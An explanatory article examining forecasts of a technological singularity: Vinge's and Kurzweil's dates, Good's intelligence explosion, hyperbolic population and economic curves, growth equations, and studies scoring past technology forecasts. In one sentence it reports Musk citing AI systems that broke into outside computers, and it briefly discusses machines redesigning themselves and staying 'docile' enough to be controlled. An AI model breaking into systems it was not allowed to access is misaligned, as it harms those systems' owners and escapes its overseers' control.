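# Forecasts of an Imminent Technological Singularity: Their Record and the Real-World Constraints on Them

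## What is the technological singularity, and when was it supposed to happen?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life in ways people cannot now foresee. In most versions, machines more intelligent than people drive the change. Scientists and futurists have been predicting dates for it since the 1960s. The best known are Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who in 1993 expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who since 2005 has placed the singularity in 2045. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and others are three to nineteen years away. In 2026, several leaders of technology companies said the singularity had already begun.

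The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no value, such as x = 0 for 1/x, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. Applied to technology, it refers to three different claims: that technological change keeps accelerating, that intelligent machines will start a runaway process by designing better machines, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. Writers often treat these as one claim, although any one of them could be true while the others are false.

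### Change that keeps accelerating

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann remarked to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam that the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Ulam's recollection of the conversation. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) later developed the idea into a theory. He defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly alters human life. He derives it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each advance in an information technology supplies better tools for designing the next, so capability grows exponentially.

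Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period, so the quantity always takes the same time to double. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads on a lake. Suppose the pads cover 1/128 of the surface, a little under 0.8 per cent, and their area doubles every three days. After seven doublings, or 21 days, they cover the whole lake. An owner who sees that the last three days added about 0.4 per cent of the lake, and expects the same addition every three days, would predict that the pads will cover only about 3.5 per cent by then. Kurzweil thinks that most long-range forecasts of technology go wrong in this way.

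The lily pads stop spreading once they cover the lake, but a technology that grows exponentially need not have such an end point. The curve never reaches infinity, and because it rises by the same ratio every year, no year on it stands out from the rest. Kurzweil accepts this. He writes that growth rates will stay finite, and in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he repeats that he means "singularity" as a metaphor. Anyone who wants a date from such a curve therefore has to choose what level will count as the singularity.

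### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

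Even if a machine can improve on its designers' work, the argument doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how long each round takes. Easy improvements tend to come first. If each generation gains less than the one before, the total gain can be modest and the process can level off. An explosion requires the machines' ability to grow faster than the difficulty of improving them further, and Good assumed that it would.

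Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that it has the advantage that people can in principle check for it, because a system either is or isn't building its own successor without human direction. In practice there is a middle ground. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code with no human involvement.

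Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, which is a lower standard than Good's. Most writers treat it as a stage on the way to the singularity. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition.

### A future that nobody can predict

Vinge adopted Good's loop and argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, the world will differ from our past as radically as human life differs from that of the lower animals, and our old models of the future will be useless. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. The more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

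This version requires superhuman intelligence. Vinge wrote that acceleration without it would give us only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a talk to software engineers, Vinge (2005) said that nothing need become infinite at a singularity, and that the transition could be a "soft takeoff" lasting years or a "hard" one lasting days or hours.

Kurzweil, by contrast, holds that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he makes many. Predicting the singularity's date from a trend is in tension with defining it as the point where extrapolation fails, because the prediction assumes that the future is orderly enough to extrapolate. Vinge seems to have recognized this difficulty. In 2005 he advised, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated," although his own 1993 forecast had rested on one.

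### The dates

Good was early to propose both the idea and a date for it. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. From that trend he concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years: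 "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

These two statements set different deadlines. The thirty-year deadline, counted from 1993, passed in 2023 without the event. The calendar deadline is 2030, so that forecast is still open. If it fails, it will be hard to score, because "surprised" could mean that a later date had a one-in-five chance or a one-in-a-hundred chance.

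Vinge described how his forecast might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress, and the singularity might never come. By 2005 he was presenting the singularity as one of four scenarios. The others were a collapse of computing, a levelling-off of hardware, and law enforcement that reaches everywhere. He still thought the singularity was the most likely of the non-disastrous scenarios.

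Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine's conversation has to be indistinguishable from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. People usually shorten this forecast to human-level AI by 2029. He expects the singularity itself in 2045. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, calls human-level machine intelligence "just the precursor".

The sixteen-year gap comes from the level of computing Kurzweil chose as his threshold. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's reasoning, he rules out the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He expects that in the mid-2040s, the computing capacity the world produces in a year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. Kurzweil assumed that information technology doubles in power about every year, which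 multiplies it by roughly a thousand each decade. On the same curve, a threshold of a million times would have given the mid-2030s, and a trillion would have given the mid-2050s. The date therefore depends as much on a judgement about how much computing would amount to a transformation as it does on measurement.

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel repeats the 2029 forecast on its cover, and in the introduction he again puts the singularity at around 2045 and writes that "we have kept on schedule". His main evidence is that a dollar, after inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the earlier book came out. That growth is slower than the 2005 schedule of doubling every year, which would have given a factor of about 260,000 over the roughly eighteen years in between. A factor of 11,200 corresponds to doubling about every sixteen months.

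Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, claimed in January 2026 that the singularity had already begun, and he repeated the claim in a post on 22 July. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he cited AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. Altman said much the same on a podcast that month. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity.

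The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, traces such remarks by Musk back to 2017 in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and complains that, so far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at least tied it to something observable. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, the text of a lecture he gave in October, takes the word to mean that AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole. He quotes Vinge in support, but the quoted passage starts from greater-than-human intelligence, which Clark's definition doesn't require.

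The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a reason why claims that the singularity has begun are hard to settle. As The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports, he compares the moment to falling through the horizon of a black hole, where everything seems the same to the person falling as it did before. If he is right, such a claim is nearly impossible to refute, but nobody can count it as a forecast that came true either.

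The table shows how the main predictions stood in December 2026.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Due date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine ("more probable than not") | End of the twentieth century | Past: did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence "during the next thirty years" | 2023 | Past: did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 | The same event, in calendar years | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
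| Kurzweil | 2005 | Means to overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing | About 2020 | Past: did not happen |
| Kurzweil | 2005, restated 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005, restated 2024 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Musk | January 2026, repeated in July | The singularity has begun | Already under way | Too vague to judge: no definition |
| Clark | October 2026 | The singularity has begun, as faster science | Already under way | Too vague to judge: no stated threshold |

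### Machine milestones and human lives

Most rows of the table concern what machines can do. Only Kurzweil's forecast about disease and ageing is directly about how people live, yet the singularity matters to people outside computer science because it would change human life. Machine milestones and changes in human life need separate scores. A machine milestone is an ability that someone can test in a laboratory, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. A transformation of human life would appear in people's health, how long they live, the work they do and what they can afford.

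The "precursor" that Kurzweil expected by 2030 includes machines as intelligent as humans, but also tiny robots in our bodies and surroundings that overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen life. If in 2029 a computer passed every version of the Turing test anyone could devise, but people still died at about the ages they do now and hundreds of millions remained poor, Kurzweil would have been right about machine intelligence and wrong about nearly all its expected benefits. His forecast about disease shows how this can happen. He reasoned that biology was becoming an information technology and would therefore improve at the pace of computing. Reading and altering genes did become far cheaper and quicker, but treatments also have to work safely in patients, and faster computers alone don't ensure that.

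Part of the 2026 quarrel comes from the same confusion. Musk pointed to what machines do in mathematics and hacking. Marcus replied, among other things, that employers were hiring people again after boasting that AI would replace them, and that the promised age of abundance had not arrived. Machines could do what Musk described without having changed anyone's life, so Marcus's facts about jobs and prosperity do not show that the machines are weak.

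## Why do curves of past growth seem to point to a singularity?

Estimates of the world's past population and economic output fit hyperbolic curves well, and a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a date that can be calculated. People who extended these curves found dates in the twenty-first century. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If a quantity takes 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, all the doublings fit within 200 years, so the quantity passes every finite level before then. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold before he could name 2045.

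### A population formula that ran out in November 2026

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois made the best-known calculation. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the formula that fitted them best. They arrived at

N = (1.79 × 10¹¹) / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

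where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bracket shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. The decimal corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026 and also Heinz von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact day was a joke. The statistical fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way.

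The exponent is so close to 1 that two population figures are enough to find a rough date. When the exponent is exactly 1, the reciprocal of the population, 1/N, falls in a straight line, and the singularity is where the line reaches zero. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) puts the world's population at 1.625 billion in 1900 and 3.019 billion in 1960. The reciprocals, per billion, are 0.615 and 0.331, so the line fell by 0.284 in sixty years. At that rate it would reach zero seventy years later, in 2030. Replacing the 1960 figure with the 1950 figure of 2.516 billion moves the date eleven years later, to 2041.

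The next table compares the full formula's values with the actual figures, which come from Kremer up to 1990, DeLong (1998) for the end of the 1990s, and Yakovenko for 2023.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6 (in 1998) |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 8 (8.06 in 2023) |

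For three decades the real population was larger than the formula required. By 2020 the formula was more than three times too high.

Writers disagree about when world population stopped following the curve. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, treats 1960 as the last year the equation held. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) gives about 1993, and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. The earlier date makes sense if the measure is the growth rate, and the later one if it is the number of people. Under the formula, growth should have risen from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth reached about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then slowed. By then population was already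 above the formula's prediction, and it stayed above until about 1993.

Von Foerster and colleagues had thought the date fairly secure. Their formula missed the historical estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. They calculated that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. But when they ran the formula backwards, it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The formula's close fit over two thousand years was no evidence that it worked outside that period.

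The forecast, however, was that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had over the previous two millennia. The paper was meant as an argument for birth control, and it concludes that our descendants will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". It proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then.

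### The feedback between people and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues offered only a loose explanation for the curve. Animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The economist Kremer replaced this explanation with a two-part mechanism.

The first part is that more people produce more ideas. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, doubling the population doubles the number of inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

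The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology produces more food, families respond by having more surviving children, and the larger population brings income per person back to where it started. Together the two parts imply hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

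Kremer compared the world population's growth rate with its size over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation. The figures for early periods are close to guesses, but the result hardly changed when he excluded everything before 200 BC. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, advanced faster technologically. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the world curve is, because many things besides population rose over the same centuries.

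The feedback failed at its Malthusian step, in which better technology leads to more people. Kremer's simplest model assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but people can only have children so fast. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. Richer parents tend to have fewer children, partly because time spent on children costs them more in lost wages and partly because they invest more in each child's education. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth therefore speeds up for a long time and then slows down, without any famine or environmental collapse. He published the model decades after the slowdown began, so it explains the slowdown only in hindsight.

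The curve may also be less regular than it looks. Yakovenko finds that population figures follow one curve up to about 1700, which reaches infinity in the year 3130, and a steeper one from 1700 to 2000, which reaches it in 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, somebody fitting the curve in 1700 would have been wrong by eleven centuries, because the data contained no sign of the coming change. That would contradict Alexander's claim that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England, given modern methods, would always have found a singularity in the early twenty-first century.

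Yakovenko now expects population to peak in 2030 at about 8.2 billion. That forecast also depends on the choice of formula, because he modifies the hyperbola to stay finite and its peak falls at exactly the date where the singularity would have been. When Alexander wrote in 2019, the usual expectation was that population would stabilize only towards the end of the century.

### Dates from economic output

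Economic output gives a steeper curve than population does, because output is the number of people multiplied by what each produces, and both were rising from about 1700. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from year 1 to 1973 followed a hyperbola in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the time left before a critical date, when the curve goes to infinity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fits population and economic series together and gets a critical date of 2052, plus or minus ten years.

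David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, made the most careful attempt of this kind. He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC and allowed for chance, so that a plague or an unusually good century could change the economy's later course. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, though Roodman did not expect output to become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and that steady growth is not its natural state.

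These dates are close to one another and to Kurzweil's 2045, but their agreement is weak evidence. The output models fit similar curves to the same history, and Kurzweil's date depends on a threshold he chose. Recent history also counts against these dates. Alexander's charts show that the world economy's doubling time fell for most of history but stopped falling in about 1960. The economy kept growing, but its growth stopped speeding up, as one would expect if faster population growth had been driving the acceleration.

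### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) bases his case on technology instead of population. He accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, looks exponential for a while and levels off near a limit. But when one method reaches its limit, he argues, engineers move to another, and a new S-curve continues the growth. Mechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Because better tools speed up further progress and success attracts more money, he expects the whole series to rise faster than exponentially.

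Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines built during the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth, which is slower than hyperbolic growth. The doubling time shrinks but never reaches zero, so the curve stays finite at every date and contains no singularity.

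He extended the law to progress in general and to human lifespan. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000 years; his figure is higher because he assumed that the doubling itself would speed up. A larger difficulty is that progress in general, unlike computing speed per dollar, has no unit of measurement.

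Later figures for computing support exponential growth but not the shrinking doubling time that Kurzweil's law required. The sixteen-month doubling time implied by his 2024 figures is longer than the one he gave in 2001.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of picking points that fitted his curves. In his reply, published as Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil says that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asks whether anyone believes that a calculator from 1901 could compete with a computer from 2001. This is good evidence that computing improved enormously, but it doesn't show that the improvement will keep getting faster.

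The prediction of ever faster growth depends on how he combined different technologies into one curve. If most points on a chart come from the age of chips, and a few come from much older machines that improved more slowly, a smooth curve through all of them has to bend upwards, and extending it predicts still faster growth. But the bend may exist only because engineers once switched from a slow-improving technology to a fast-improving one. Chip engineers around 2000 had their own reasons for doubt. Companies had been racing to beat an industry roadmap, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential. The engineers also expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the speed gains they had brought before.

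The physicist Theodore Modis objects to the idea of an endless series. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that small S-curves add up to larger S-curves, which also level off. An S-curve arises when the rate of growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains. Early on, the remainder hardly changes, so the curve is almost identical to an exponential. He calculates that the two differ by 15 per cent only when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, which leaves room for about a sevenfold increase. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted total oil production in the United States about as well as an S-curve did, and the two separated only after that.

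Modis is right that an exponential trend does not prove that growth will continue. But if we cannot tell an S-curve from an exponential using early data, we cannot tell how high the ceiling is either. His own forecasts had this problem. He expected internet use in the European Union to stop growing not far above 67 per cent of the population, and use outside the United States and the EU to reach a temporary ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years. About nine in ten EU residents now go online, as do more than two-thirds of people worldwide. Even if machine intelligence follows an S-curve, its ceiling could be far enough above human ability to allow Good's ultraintelligent machine.

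### Which events count as milestones?

Kurzweil also lists the great events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and observes that the gaps between them keep shrinking. Part of this pattern would appear in almost any list that runs up to the present. An event from a hundred years ago cannot be followed by a thousand-year gap. People also know more about recent centuries and pick more events from them. A scholar in 1500 who listed the turning points of history would probably have found them clustered near 1500.

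Modis tried to make the choice less personal by combining thirteen lists, twelve of them from other people, as Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes. His dates are mostly averages of several events that fell close together. This reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but it cannot remove a preference for recent events that all thirteen lists share.

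Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the combined list, which gave predictions that could be tested. The S-curve put the fastest change at around 1990. A later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that the exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. This counts against the exponential, though not decisively, because a supporter of Kurzweil could propose the smartphone or gene editing, and no rule determines what qualifies as a milestone. The S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033. Modis suggests that it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, so his alternative to the singularity still allows for a large change soon.

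### When does growth run away?

We cannot tell from past curves whether growth will accelerate again, because that depends on whether a feedback like Kremer's will exist in the future. Let I be the level of technology or machine ability, and suppose that it rises at a rate of a × I^p per year, where a is a constant. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that I becomes infinite at a finite date if p is greater than 1, but not if p is 1 or less.

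If the starting level is 1 and initial growth is 5 per cent a year, the level after a century is about 12 with p at 0.5 and about 148 with p at 1, where growth is exponential. With p at 1.1, the level becomes infinite after 200 years. With p at 2, which is about the value in von Foerster's formula, it does so after 20. A small error in measuring p can therefore determine whether the curve reaches a singularity within a few lifetimes or never reaches one.

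Measuring p for AI is harder than measuring it for population. People can be counted, but intelligence has no natural unit, so p can change with the scale used to measure ability. Jafari and colleagues propose a scale based on errors in a fixed set of tests, but acknowledge that the choice of measure is a limitation. They also note that limits on electricity, cooling and the movement of data can prevent runaway growth even where the feedback is strong.

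In an equation that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones, the technology added each year is proportional to R^ψ × A^φ, where R is the number of researchers and A is the existing level of technology. The exponent ψ measures how much extra researchers add, and φ measures how far past discoveries make new ones easier. With a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates toward a singularity only if φ is greater than 1. Kremer rules this out for the modern economy. The growth of income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century, and a φ above 1 would have required an even larger rise in the twentieth, which did not happen. If φ is below 1, growth slows when the number of researchers is fixed, and steady growth requires that number to keep rising.

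*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, it estimates that research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The steady exponential growth in Kurzweil's charts therefore depended on companies hiring more and more researchers, which they cannot do indefinitely once populations stop growing.

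AI might remove this limit. Alexander, who credits most of the argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, observes that for most of history more wealth meant more food, which supported more people, some of whom became inventors. Industrial wealth went into machines such as tractors, which don't invent anything. If AI systems can do research, wealth can produce more researchers again, and hyperbolic growth could resume even if the systems are not much smarter than people. Alexander calls this part of his essay very speculative.

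Whether the equation produces runaway growth depends on how many more researchers better technology can supply. If R grows in proportion to A^m, growth runs away when φ + mψ is greater than 1. Kremer, for example, calculates φ as 0.4 and ψ as 1.2, assuming that one equation describes both ancient and modern times. With those values, m must be greater than 0.5, so a fourfold improvement in technology would have to more than double the number of researchers. Human populations do not supply researchers at anything like that rate when richer families have fewer children.

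The findings of Bloom and colleagues do not rule out a runaway on these terms. The number of researchers needed to double chip density rose eighteenfold, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a roughly millionfold increase in forty years. If chips had been able to do the research, the supply of researchers could have grown far faster than the need for them. The case is weaker for the whole economy, which takes about 23 to 35 years to double at 2 to 3 per cent annual growth, while the research needed to sustain that growth doubles every thirteen. Spending a constant share of output on AI researchers would sustain that growth only if they kept getting cheaper or better.

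All of this assumes that AI can replace researchers completely. If a new drug still needs years of trials in patients, or a new chip still needs a factory that takes years to build, a million more AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. Measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research help estimate m for software, where experiments can be quick, but they are of little use for estimating it in medicine or manufacturing.

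## How often have dated predictions about technology come true?

Another way to judge a predicted date is to check how earlier predictions of the same kind turned out. Several researchers have scored old technology forecasts, and most found that fewer than half came true on time. But published success rates vary widely, from 7 to 86 per cent for Kurzweil alone, and much of that spread depends on what the scorer accepts as true.

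### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities grade every item. A 1 or 2 meant that the prediction had come true, with 1 kept for remarkable predictions. A 3 meant that it had not happened yet but still might, and a 4 or 5 that it was wrong, with 5 kept for predictions the judge found baffling. About 45 of the 100 had an average grade of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

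The panel gave its best grades to predictions of cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. It gave its worst to predictions of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence. The economist John Kay adds undersea colonies, weather control and artificial moons for lighting cities to the misses. He also mentions automated grocery stores, which engineers could have built but customers didn't want.

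Accuracy differed widely between fields. Albright sorted the predictions into nine groups and found that about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight groups, which included health, transport and aerospace, the figure was 50 per cent or less. He attributes the difference to the fact that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. This supports Kurzweil's practice of extrapolating trends in computing, but it doesn't justify extending the same curve to medicine.

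Andy Hines, a professional futurist who expected a better result, graded the same list. He judged that 49 of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and that another 25 or so were close. His strict count is near Albright's, but counting the close ones as successes would raise the rate to almost three-quarters.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better than 45 per cent. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. That statement is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred their confidence from the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener put these at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which is a probability of between 17 and 83 per cent. If the second list really was less likely than the first, they must have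 given each item on the first list a better than 83 per cent chance. They were therefore badly overconfident. It is harder to tell whether they were bad forecasters, because 45 correct answers out of 100 could be impressive or poor depending on how obvious they seemed in 1967, and nobody asked other experts about the same items at the time.

### Why one study found 14 per cent and another 76

Kahn and Wiener's list came from a single book. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) took forecasts from many sources and tested whether nine attributes explained which ones succeeded. Only the forecaster's method and the lead time (the number of years between a forecast and the date it names) made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts with lead times of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39 per cent of the time, and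 those with longer lead times only 14 per cent.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found far better results for forecasts with lead times of 20 years or more. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. At least four from a group of ten senior Army scientists judged each statement, and the average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

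The two teams used different definitions of success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti required a working system to exist in any country by 2020, and counted one that had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a new kind of drone would appear in 2020. Under the first rule, the drone has to appear between 2014 and 2026. If it appeared in 2010, the forecast would fail under that rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's. If it appeared in 2024, the results would be reversed.

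So a failure in the first study doesn't necessarily mean that the technology was late or never came. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This counts against the view that technology always arrives later than promised, but the finding covers technology in general, so we can learn little from it about people who predict revolutions.

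They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. An expert may know which projects are feasible and well funded without knowing how long they will take. A forecast of the singularity could likewise predict the event correctly but get the date wrong.

Both teams had to leave out forecasts too vague to check, so the published rates cover only specific forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the project behind Fye's paper, which the US Department of Defense commissioned. The first round covered 310 verified forecasts. For an extension, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055.

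Kott and Perconti were also generous in some ways, allowing partial credit and not asking whether armies had adopted a technology widely. They were strict when an author had written that something might be available if research went well, scoring the statement as though he had said it would be. They pooled authors who disagreed, so the 0.76 is not the record of any single forecaster. One statement on the list was that an electromagnetic gun would be operating on an aircraft by 2020, and another was that no ground or air platform would have such a gun, so at most one of them could be right.

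The paper gives a still higher figure, 89 per cent, by counting as correct every statement that pointed to a field where research was active and had made significant progress. That figure may help a manager decide what research to fund, but it doesn't measure whether the predicted dates were right. By that standard, a 1960 forecast of commercial fusion power by 1980 would count as correct.

The military result agrees with Albright's in one respect. Both panels found that forecasters did better with information than with physical things, although the lists they judged were written about thirty years apart. In the military list, statements about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots than for other technologies.

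### Kurzweil on 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. The volunteers' verdicts were true or weakly true in 42 per cent of cases and false or weakly false in 46 per cent. A second group, recruited through another website, graded more harshly, with 30 per cent of verdicts true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

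The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, using the same scale, and 24 of them graded every statement. They judged the statements "true" 12 per cent of the time, "weakly true" 12 per cent, "weakly false" 15 per cent and "false" 52 per cent. The volunteers were unanimous on just five statements, some of them about virtual reality, and marked all five false.

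Both sets of predictions come from the same author and book, so the drop from 42 or 30 per cent to 24 per cent fits the finding that accuracy falls as lead time increases. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers and the statements differed.

Some of the predictions that came true deserve little credit. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would fully recognize that the brain has many specialized regions, which anatomists had known for more than a century. He may have included this only to introduce the bolder predictions that followed. Armstrong still thinks that even a 30 per cent success rate is well above chance, because most of the predictions were specific and could have been wrong in many ways. He calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself.

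### From 86 per cent to 7

Kurzweil scored 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two, for a total of 127, or 86 per cent. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. The programmer Dan Luu scored that list as it stood at the time and found that 7 per cent had come true.

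| Scorer | Predictions | Counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | The same set | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, from several books | 7% |

Kurzweil and Luu scored different lists of predictions, so their figures are not directly comparable. The first three rows are a fairer comparison because they all score one book's predictions for one year. The gap in those rows between 86 per cent and 42 or 30 per cent comes from how the scorers interpreted the predictions and how lenient they were.

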